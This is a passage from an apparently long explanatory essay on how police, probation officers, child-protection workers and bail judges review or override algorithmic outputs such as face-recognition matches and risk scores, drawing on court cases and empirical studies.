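The Dillon file has no entries for the six months after January 2024. On 31 July O'Connell sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, and a judge signed the warrant the next day. Prosecutors and judges are the last people who can prevent an arrest, and either could have asked where Dillon lived and whether anything besides his face placed him in Jacksonville Beach. But they depend heavily on what the officer tells them. O'Connell's application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice of photograph. According to the complaint, it left out the phone call, the plate-reader search, Dillon's home 300 miles away and the manager's description of the man as a regular.

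Another application, in Florence, Kentucky, did not make clear that software had found the suspect. A man had tried to cash a suspicious check at a bank there on 30 August 2024, and a face search led the detective, Ryan Kilmer, to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that the man in it matched the man in the video, according to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial. Officers arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody before he got bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the check. A call to his workplace could have established this before the arrest.

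The officers who make an arrest often hear the alibi but have no control over the case. Dillon's wife told the deputy at their home that her husband had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and Dillon said he hadn't left Fort Myers in two years. The deputy answered that it wasn't his agency's investigation. He could have phoned O'Connell and passed on what they said, but he had a signed warrant and no reason to think that O'Connell hadn't already asked. Dillon spent the night in custody and got out the next day by borrowing money and pledging the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint gives 69 days, which doesn't fit its own dates.)

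When a suspect is arrested in another state, extradition can leave an alibi unexamined for months. Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting, and a jail there held her without bail as a fugitive. Her court-appointed lawyer told her that she would have to fight the charges in North Dakota, but nobody took her there until October, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. Fargo was not responsible for all of the delay, because she also had to resolve probation violations from an earlier matter in Tennessee. The Fargo police say they did not know that she was in their custody until early December. If so, the department with the most reason to check her alibi did not know for nearly five months after her arrest that it could question her.

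Her bank records and receipts showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Her defence lawyer in Fargo, Jay Greenwood, was not able to work with her and take these records to the police until mid-December. The case ended within a few days of detectives interviewing her, according to KFGO, a Fargo radio station. She left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest. Detectives could have sought the same records before applying for a warrant. They would have needed her consent or a legal demand to her bank, a modest amount of work for a case with eight felony charges.

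### "Only a lead"

Police forces have mostly responded that a match is only a lead. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said of Richardson's arrest that its detectives use every available resource and that it was incorrect to assume face recognition had been the deciding factor. But the only other technique Reason could identify was the lineup. Sheriff T.K. Waters said of Dillon's case that if an officer came to him with nothing but a face match, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to seek an arrest based on a match alone.

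Jacksonville Beach had a similar written policy, which described search results as strictly investigative leads and required officers to act on the agency's own determination of identity. O'Connell could claim to have complied, because he compared the pictures, phoned the suspect, ordered a plate search and arranged a lineup. Dillon's lawyers object that the policy never explained what counts as confirmation, so an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough, and the case record supports them. Treating a match as a lead means being ready to drop it, but O'Connell went ahead even though the only evidence against Dillon was his face and all the other evidence suggested he was innocent.

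Zibolski at first believed that his department had made no mistakes and said he didn't know for certain whether Lipps was involved, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. Later in March 2026 he acknowledged errors. The department stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of face-recognition leads. In a court filing, however, the city of Fargo denies breaking the law and says investigators used face recognition alongside other methods. In the same filing, it admits that it had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

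It is unclear what the other methods found. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps's complaint alleges that no bank witness identified her and that no transaction or record connected her with North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. The city denies that its detective did no further investigation. But even a long investigation can miss an alibi if it doesn't check where the suspect was.

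Another common reply is that an officer also compared the faces independently. O'Connell's own comparison convinced him, and Kilmer wrote that the two men matched. In 2019 police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after an officer confirmed a match by eye. Parks had been miles from the crime scene and had an alibi the police could have verified, but he spent ten days in jail, according to the ACLU.

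A visual comparison has the same flaw as the lineup, because the software has already selected for resemblance. People also tend to overestimate how well they compare faces. The complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% among professional facial examiners on simulated face searches. An officer who has just read "93%" may also be more likely to accept the match because of automation bias. Osorio's case suggests that officers can accept even a poor likeness. He and the man in the video were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed in the images filed with the court, according to Diario Judicial.

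Officials have also defended arrests by pointing to whoever approved them. The Jacksonville Beach police said that only the State Attorney's Office could decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. Fargo's mayor, Tim Mahoney, said that the warrant for Lipps showed that a court had found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. This would be a good defence if the judge had seen everything the detective knew. In the Kentucky case, Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that there was "good reason" to believe nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

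### When the match outranks the document

These police forces at least agree that a solid alibi should defeat a match. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reportedly follows the opposite rule with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets agents photograph someone on the street and search government databases for the face. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is in the country illegally. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, says the practice is irresponsible if Thompson's account is right.

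ICE could argue that a birth certificate is weak proof of identity, because it has no photograph and may belong to somebody else. That justifies checking the certificate, for instance by asking for a passport or questioning the person about its details, but it doesn't justify ignoring it. There is a real risk that the app will match the person to a lookalike, because it searches databases with 200 million images and agents take their photographs outdoors on a phone.

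404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes testimony from an official of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) about an immigration raid in Oregon. Agents scanned a detained woman's face, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. Even without an alibi or a birth certificate, anyone could tell from the conflicting names that at least one match was wrong, and so that the app's matches are not always definitive.

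Other parts of the same government department use documents to correct the software's mistakes. CBP developed Mobile Fortify, but its officers check other sources, such as federally issued identity documents, when there is a problem with a match. Airport security staff do the same. A November 2025 letter by a coalition of civil liberties groups, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), describes both practices. The signatories knew of no other American law enforcement agency with a policy of treating a face match as final.

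The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had a stricter written rule, a 2023 directive that prohibited officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement action. The directive disappeared from the department's website early in the second Trump administration, and the department had not posted a replacement when Stanley wrote. In September 2025, nine senators wrote to the head of ICE to ask how agents were using the app. In its letter two months later, the coalition asked ICE to stop using face recognition in the field and asked the department to confirm whether the directive still applied.

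Under the reported rule, a person with good evidence is worse off than Dillon was. O'Connell could have dropped the match and chose not to, whereas an ICE officer who treats the app's result as definitive has no reason to look at the evidence.

### Who had to prove it

Police do drop absurd matches, sometimes within seconds, as officers did at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. Officers there saw the contradicting fact on the screen or in someone's identity documents before anyone had committed much to the match.

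West Fargo may have handled the Lipps match in the same way. FOX 9 reports that her lawsuit claims an investigator there considered her a suspect based on the same lead but declined to seek a warrant. If that is true, two neighbouring departments responded in opposite ways to the same software result because they differed in how much more evidence they wanted before an arrest.

The slower cases went as follows.

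| Person | Distance from the crime | Time in custody | Evidence of being elsewhere | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalil Richardson | 400 miles | 86 days | Time cards | His attorney |
| Robert Dillon | Over 300 miles | One night | Home address; no plate-reader sightings | Dillon; the police themselves |
| Angela Lipps | About 1,200 miles | 163 days, partly for probation violations | Bank records and receipts | Her lawyer |
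| Alain Vizcay Osorio | In Nebraska; the crime was in Kentucky | 15 days | Proof that he was at work | Osorio |

At a trial the prosecution has to prove guilt. None of these four went to trial, and in practice three of them had to prove their innocence to get the charges dropped. Richardson and Lipps had to do this from jail, where it is hard to collect time cards or bank statements. The police could have requested the same records by phone or letter before arresting anyone.

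Distance from the crime strengthened these suspects' alibis, but those arrested in another state were held by officers who knew nothing about the case and waited weeks for extradition. Dillon, who lived in the same state as the crime, was released the next day.

Dillon's case also shows that finding evidence in a suspect's favor does not always clear him. O'Connell had the address, the denial and the plate search that found nothing more than six months before he applied for the warrant. He had already told Dillon that he was convinced, and the lineup then seemed to confirm his view. A second officer who had not made up his mind might have read the file differently, but according to the complaint, no supervisor reviewed it.

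People with weaker alibis may fare worse, and their cases may be harder to find. Richardson's employer had recorded his hours, and Lipps had used her bank account at the relevant times. Someone who was at home alone would have faced the same match and the same kind of lineup with no evidence to rebut them. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale after a low-confidence match. He always maintained that the software had picked the wrong man, but according to the ACLU, he could not get enough information from the prosecution before trial to challenge the search. Cases like his seldom appear in lists of errors because it is unclear whether the suspect was right.

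### The count and the lawsuits

The ACLU's figure of 15 wrongful arrests dates from July 2026 and is probably too low, since the complaint does not name Osorio. Cases can also take years to become public. Trevis Williams's arrest in New York in April 2025 became public after four months, but Christopher Gatlin's in St. Louis took more than three years. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested at the request of Maryland police in June 2021, did not appear in the news until April 2026. The figure also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out every match that a detective checked and dropped.

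Three of the lawsuits were active in the second half of 2026. Dillon sued in June and amended his complaint in July. He is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, O'Connell, Walters and Sheriff Waters for damages and changes in policy.

The clearest ruling has come in Osorio's suit against Kilmer. On 6 November Judge Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that Kilmer could not rely at this stage on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

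Lipps sued Fargo and its detective, Lucas Heck, in September for $10 million. In its answer, the city claims immunity and good faith, among other defences, and argues that any fault belongs to Lipps or to others outside its control. In early December, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city wants the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing the same claims again.

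## Raising a low score by hand

An official who wants to raise a low score rarely has a fact as conclusive as Jalil Richardson's alibi, because hardly anything makes a future crime certain.

A credible threat is probably the best reason to raise a score. Suppose a man on probation has a low score based on his age, convictions, job and drug use. His brother shows the probation officer a text message in which the man names a former employer, gives the address and says he has bought petrol. The form has no question about threats, so the officer has information that plainly matters but doesn't affect the score.

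Even so, the message meets only some of Meehl's conditions for overruling a formula. Anyone can check that the man sent it, but not what he will do. In an example with invented numbers, 7% of people with his score commit a new offence, and threats like his are ten times as common among those who do as among those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the threat raises his chance of reoffending from 7% to 43%, a large increase that still leaves him more likely not to reoffend. For his chance to reach 99%, such threats would have to be over 1,300 times as common among those who reoffend as among those who don't.

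A low score is therefore hardly ever obviously absurd, though it can easily be incomplete. The officer has to judge whether the new chance is high enough to justify the measures that come with the next risk level. At 43%, a police visit and weekly meetings seem reasonable, but years in prison would not.

Officials also have a motive to raise scores too often. People will ask why nobody acted if a man with a low score kills someone, but hardly anyone will notice if he spends a year under close supervision he didn't need.

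### Spain's one-way rule

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a man will attack his current or former partner again after someone reports him. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man and the woman's circumstances, and the software turns the answers into a risk level. There are now four levels (low, medium, high and extreme), each with its own compulsory protection measures. Officers must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours, a high one within a week and a medium one within 30 days, but a low one can wait for 60 or 90 days.

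Officers can raise the level by hand but cannot lower it. Under *Instrucción 1/2025*, the Spanish Interior Ministry protocol in force since mid-2025, they can raise it if they think the woman needs more protection because of signs that the form's questions do not cover. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and colleagues described the same limit in 2018 in *Integral Monitoring System in Cases of Gender Violence*.

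In at least one earlier case, Civil Guard officers lowered the software's rating of a woman's risk from "low" to "not appreciated", a level that no longer exists. They made no further inquiries and had no decisive fact, such as an alibi, to justify the change. In September 2020 Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for protecting her inadequately, according to del Pozo Pérez (2023).

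The protocol allows for decisive facts but lists them in advance. Police close a case, whatever its level, if the woman or the man has died, or if he is in custody and cannot physically reach her. These are stop items, as described earlier. Moving abroad is also on the list, but it is less decisive, and the officer protecting the woman can keep the case open. So Spain relies mainly on written rules for ruling out and leaves ruling in to officers' judgement, which makes sense because the facts that settle a forecast nearly always rule someone out.

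Officers accept the risk level assigned by the VioGén software about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The Times adds that about 8% of the women at the old "not appreciated" level and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. It also reports that current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been at one of the two lowest levels.

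Those 55 deaths are a serious failure, but they don't show that the levels were meaningless. In July 2018 the two lowest levels held 91% of active cases, according to González Álvarez and colleagues. If that share is typical, the other 9% accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths, so a killing was very roughly eight times as likely in a higher-level case. The comparison is crude, because levels change over time and women at higher levels get more protection.

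Officers would also have found it very hard to pick out the 55 by hand. VioGén had handled the cases of more than 831,500 women by January 2025, so about three in 10,000 were later killed. A warning sign 100 times as common among those women as among the rest would raise the chance of a killing only to about 3%, so an officer who acted on it would be wrong 97 times in 100. The officer should still act, because the main result is more police protection for a woman with a 3% chance of being murdered.

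The Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* argues that officers who keep 95% of the results have in effect left the decision to an algorithm. The percentage alone can't establish this, though it may be right. Officers might keep that many results out of automation bias, or because they seldom learn anything that the form leaves out. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know whether the women whose risk level officers raised were in more danger than women with the same answers whose level was left unchanged.

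The figures on harm and killings also predate the current version. The government announced an overhaul in January 2025 after questions about how well the system worked (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new version has extra risk indicators and recalibrated algorithms, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025).

### 27,480 overrides in the United States

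*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) is one of the largest studies of overrides. It covers the records of 259,571 people on US federal probation or supervised release. A probation officer scores each person on 15 predictors, and the total, from 0 to 18 points, puts the person in one of four bands: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. The officer can then move the person to another band.

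Officers did this to 10.6% of the people, or 27,480, and about 99% of the moves were upward. Nearly half of the overridden people who had scored low went straight to the high band. In the two years after their assessment, 15.0% of all overridden people had a new arrest, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample. (This is partly because so many of them had low scores to begin with.)

The original bands had sorted these people quite well. The rate of new arrests was 7.0% among those who had scored low, 18.7% in the low/moderate band and 27.9% in the moderate band. After the overrides, the rate was 16.9% in both the moderate and the high band, so a high rating no longer indicated a greater risk than a moderate one.

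The usual summary of such results is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Cohen and colleagues calculated the AUC for only the people whose bands were overridden, first with the original bands and then with the new ones.

| Type of override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
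|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offender policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss in predictive accuracy came from policy overrides for sex offenders. A policy override applies to everyone in a category named in a written rule. The categories here also included persistently violent people, those with severe mental illness and young people with long records. Officers put 93% of the sex offenders whose scores they overrode in the high band. With so many in the same band, it could barely distinguish between them by risk, so an AUC close to 0.5 was almost inevitable. This result is evidence against the policy, but it provides little evidence about how well officers judge individual cases.

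The study counted arrests of every kind, while a defender could argue that the policy exists to prevent rare and terrible crimes. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, looked at new sexual offences separately among sex offenders in Ontario. The risk tool there predicted these offences about as well as reoffending in general, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.77. Overrides made its predictions worse, especially for sex offenders, because assessors raised their risk too far. US federal policy has since changed to require officers to finish a thorough background investigation before they assign a sex offender's supervision level.

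Discretionary overrides are closer to the case of the threatening text message, because an officer decides that one person's score is wrong. With these overrides, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers mostly moved people up by a single band, and the new bands still had some predictive value.

However, an AUC among overridden people does not test whether officers chose the right people to raise. If they had raised everyone in the group by one band, the ranking within the group and the AUC would have stayed the same, however well or badly they had chosen. A better test compares overridden people with others who had the same original band. Cohen and two other researchers did this in an earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments and found that the two groups reoffended at similar rates. On the face of it, the officers' judgment added no useful information to the score.

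### Counting the same fact twice

The officers' explanations suggest why. Federal officers must justify each discretionary override in writing, and Cohen and colleagues sorted the reasons for 11,502 of them. Substance abuse was the most common, at 25.1%. Failure to comply with supervision accounted for 12.4% and criminal history for 9.6%. More than half of the reasons, including these three, were factors the score already includes.

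Raising a score because of a fact it already includes counts that fact twice. Suppose 10% of people with a certain record reoffend, or 20% if they also have a drug problem. A score that includes the drug problem already puts the person at 20%. If an officer reads about the drug problem in the file, remembers that it doubles the risk and moves the person up to a band where 40% reoffend, the officer doubles the risk a second time.

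Officers can fairly object that a form may record that someone uses drugs but not how severe the problem is. Many of them wrote at length about severe addiction and failure to seek treatment, apparently because they thought the score gave these too little weight. Severity can be information the officer has and the score lacks. But the officer should then compare this person with other drug users who have the same score, since many of them will be severely addicted too. An officer who compares him with people who don't use drugs is counting his drug use twice.

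MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* calls the practice "double dipping". MHS publishes the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a risk tool widely used in Canada and the United States. MHS advises assessors to address the problem without changing the score, so an addicted person would get a place in a treatment programme without moving to a higher risk band.

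Another 36% of the discretionary overrides were based on matters that the policy categories covered, such as sex offending or mental illness. Officers also raised people because a court had ordered electronic monitoring or because fines were unpaid. Both make more work for the officer but are not about risk, so it would be unfair to count these overrides as failed predictions.

A supervisor had to approve each of these overrides, but this evidently did not stop officers from counting facts twice, perhaps because a vivid account of someone's addiction persuades the supervisor for the same reason it persuaded the officer. A supervisor would have to compare the stated reason with the items on the form to notice the double counting.

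### The Canadian studies

The findings of Canadian studies mostly match those of the American one. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records on 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

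Assessors also use overrides to lower risk levels. In Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), a study of 3,646 people in Quebec, assessors changed only 237 risk levels and lowered 144 of those. Upward and downward overrides had different results, but predictive accuracy, measured by AUC, fell for the overridden group as a whole.

Results from a larger Quebec sample were closer to Ontario's. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2023) studied 15,744 people assessed with the same tool. Of these, 4.1% had an override, and about three-quarters of the overrides were upward. People with low scores who were serving a sentence for a violent or sexual crime and had shown a negative attitude, for example by being intimidating or controlling, were ten times as likely as others to have their level raised. Frechette and Lussier suggest that assessors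 distinguished between predicting risk and managing it. An assessor may accept that a man is unlikely to reoffend but still raise his level so that he is watched closely.

This is an understandable use of the override, but it makes the level misleading for the next official who reads it. It also makes unequal treatment possible. Orton and colleagues found that override use in Ontario varied with gender and race, and MHS cites a Quebec study in which assessors raised the levels of Black youths more often than those of white youths.

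The most complete summary is *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), which covers 21 studies of eight risk tools. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the average AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. The review probably includes several of the studies described here, so it isn't entirely independent of them. Still, overrides appear to reduce accuracy across different tools, for both young offenders and adults.

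### When supervision changes the outcome

All of these studies compare forecasts with what happened later, but an override also changes how officials treat the person. Suppose an officer correctly picks out 100 people whose scores imply a 7% chance of reoffending but whose real chance is 20%. The officer raises their level, and close supervision prevents 13 of the 20 expected offences. The records then show that 7% reoffended, as the scores predicted, so the officer appears to have been wrong.

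Close supervision can also cause the opposite error, making an unnecessary override look justified. Frequent meetings and drug tests may reveal offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, or cause someone to lose a job, which makes a new offence more likely. Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding arrests for merely breaking the rules of supervision.

They considered whether good supervision might explain their results and rejected the idea because 15.0% of the overridden people had a new arrest under both the original and the adjusted bands. That argument doesn't work because the two figures describe the same people sorted in two ways, so they had to be equal whatever effect supervision had.

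Another of their results answers this better. Among people at the same final level of supervision, those raised to it by officers had about 60% lower odds of a new arrest than matched people who were there because of their scores. If the officers' forecasts were right, supervision must have worked far better on the people they raised. That is hard to believe of someone raised from the lowest band to the highest, though supervision could easily hide a smaller difference in risk.

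*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, seems at first to contradict the other studies. It covered 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a cutoff between two levels of supervision. Officers gave 1,254 of them stricter supervision than their scores indicated, and 941 more lenient supervision. Within three years, 55% of those given stricter supervision were arrested again, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the score. After various adjustments for differences between the groups, reoffending was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower with stricter supervision. More lenient supervision made no significant difference.

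Assamidanov and Powell stress that Georgia assigned parole officers to parolees at random, which would be very useful for comparing the parolees of strict and lenient officers. But their main calculation compares parolees who had an override with parolees who did not, and officers chose who got one. The parolees whose scores they raised had more violent convictions, which Assamidanov and Powell take as a sign that officers picked riskier people and that the true benefit is larger than calculated. But the same parolees had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again anyway. The calculation adjusts for recorded differences like these but not for whatever else the officers knew.

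Even if stricter supervision caused the whole reduction, that would not show that the officers were good at spotting risk. Suppose an officer picked 100 parolees at random, and close supervision cut their reoffending rate from 62% to 55%. The overrides would have prevented seven people from reoffending, even though the officer had not assessed anyone's risk. That benefit would be a reason to supervise more parolees closely, however they are chosen.

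The two kinds of study are therefore compatible. Cohen and colleagues asked whether overrides sort people by risk better than the score does, and found that they sort them worse. Assamidanov and Powell asked whether the extra supervision that follows an upward override reduces reoffending, and found some evidence that it does. An officer could be a poor forecaster and still do some good. (Overrides by bail judges raise a similar problem, because a defendant in jail has little chance to show whether he would have offended.)

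An agency could separate the two effects by granting a random half of its officers' ordinary requests for stricter supervision. If the people in the refused half reoffended more than others with the same score, that would show the officers had noticed a risk that the score missed. Comparing reoffending between the two halves would show the effect of the stricter supervision.

### Overrides based on a decisive fact

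None of this evidence separates adjustments based on broken-leg facts from other adjustments. Guay and Parent mention broken legs in their title, but their figures cover every kind of adjustment. The federal study sorts reasons under broad headings such as "violent history or propensity", which an officer might choose after reading a threat to burn down a house or after counting an old assault conviction twice.

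Decisive facts are probably also too rare to affect the averages. If 1% of the 13,228 federal discretionary overrides rested on such a fact, that would be about 130 people, and the AUC would hardly change even if officers were right about all of them. Orton and colleagues give a good example of a reason to override downward, a high-scoring person who is physically incapacitated, but fewer than 1% of the people in their Ontario sample had a downward override for any reason.

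There is good evidence against raising scores because of facts already on the form, but almost none about raising them because of a new fact, as in the case of the man with the petrol. To get some, agencies would have to record what the new fact was, whether the form already covered it and whether anyone else could check it, and then follow those cases separately. When a threat is serious, no agency could decently refuse protection to a random half of the targets, but agencies could still count how often the police went to the man's home and found the petrol.

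## When reviewers catch the system's mistakes

The probation studies show how overrides turned out on average, but not whether officers could tell a wrong score from a right one, because nobody knew which scores were wrong. An override helps only if the reviewer notices that a result is wrong and replaces it with a better decision. Researchers have tested both conditions in child protection and bail, and their findings vary widely from place to place.

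### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave wrong scores to a group of real cases. When someone phones the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records on the family. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another call about a child. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

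The fault lay in live database queries, some of which returned zeros when the records contained something else. A family with several earlier investigations could therefore look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with what the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or close, but some calls had carried the mandatory label by mistake and others had wrongly lacked it. (Some of the differences arose only because the records had changed as cases developed.)

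Workers sent an investigator in 66% of all calls with the label and in 57% of calls labeled by mistake. So they were somewhat more willing to seek a supervisor's approval to override the label when it was wrong. Not all of the investigations in the mislabeled calls were errors, since a family with a removal score of 17 instead of 18 may well need a visit.

The workers were better at spotting risk that the score had missed. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The extra visits seem to have been worthwhile, because the agency went on to provide services to more than half of the families it visited in the first group, compared with 15% of those it visited in the second. Treating people as riskier than their score went badly in the probation studies. It probably went better here because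 the hotline workers could see facts that the fault had kept out of the score, whereas probation officers often counted the same facts twice.

The workers may not have recognised any particular score as wrong, however. Someone who ignored the displayed score and read the family's records would also have made decisions that fit the correct score better, because the correct score summarises those records. The workers did pay some attention to the software. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

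De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the workers' access to the original records and partly to their training, since they had learned to screen calls before the software existed. Newer workers might rely on it more. The software also didn't show how it reached a score. If it had displayed the inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero entered for a family with a long history, but might equally have trusted the inputs and stopped opening the records.

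Judges in Maryland corrected errors more selectively, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. Officials there sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly low for violent offences.

### A score that hardly mattered

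*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test at a selective American university. The researchers built two models from slightly different historical data to predict each applicant's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

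Applicants whose officers saw the higher of the two models' scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed widely.

This is reassuring about arbitrary errors, but officers who ignored the score would have produced the same result, and they would also have missed any useful information in it. The university used no cutoff, and officers treated the score mainly as a hint about which applications to read early. A police match or a mandatory label puts far more pressure on the reviewer. Nobody could check whether either score was wrong, because there is no correct answer to who deserves a place.

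However, Lee and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Measuring bail judges against an algorithm

It is harder to measure whether overriding the system improves decisions, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) got around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

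The law gives bail judges there the narrow task of releasing most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. Misconduct means missed court dates and new arrests before the case ends. An algorithm scores each defendant and recommends release or detention, and the judge may overrule it for any reason. The 2023 working-paper version by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

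A strict judge may see little misconduct because she releases few people, so the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them offend or miss court. The researchers estimate how many of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have offended or missed court. If the estimate is 10, the judge would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking. A judge who ranks defendants the same way as the algorithm will match its result, even if she prefers to release more or fewer people.

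The judge jailed some of the algorithm's 80, so the researchers can't count the 10 directly and instead estimate it from other judges' cases. Defendants go to whichever judge is on shift, which is close to random, so every judge sees a similar mix of people. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, and fit a line through the points. The line's value at a 100% release rate estimates the misconduct rate if judges released everyone below that score. The researchers don't have to extend the line far, because some judges already release nearly all of these defendants. They then repeat this for other scores, match each judge to the right point, and adjust for luck.

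In the published version, Angelova and colleagues report that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. According to the working paper, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

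The overall figures also suggest that judges did worse than chance. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have offended or missed court if judges had released everybody. Among the 83% whom judges did release, the rate was 15.9%. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have offended or missed court, which means the judges on the whole jailed the safer people. The 9% is rough, since an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

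When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. The weighting allows for judges who were pursuing something other than a low misconduct rate, since they might, for example, care much more about violence than about missed hearings. With a more cautious estimate that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, the share was at least 87%. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the differences between judges.

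### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, for similar defendants, and gave similar weight to the facts used in the score. Their advantage therefore seems to come from private information. In this city, that included details printed on the judge's report but not used in the score, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charges and warnings from pretrial officers.

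Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts in the score. The model represents what the judges would have decided if they had followed their usual habits consistently. The worse judges were less accurate than the model of their decisions, like the clinicians Lewis Goldberg studied. The better judges were more accurate than the model of theirs, so whatever they added to the facts in the score was useful.

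The worse judges were more likely to jail people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports contained a warning, such as a threat to others, although these warnings do predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, which meant guessing what the defendant could afford because the reports didn't include that information. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

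The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing for another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, but the better judges' rates hardly changed.

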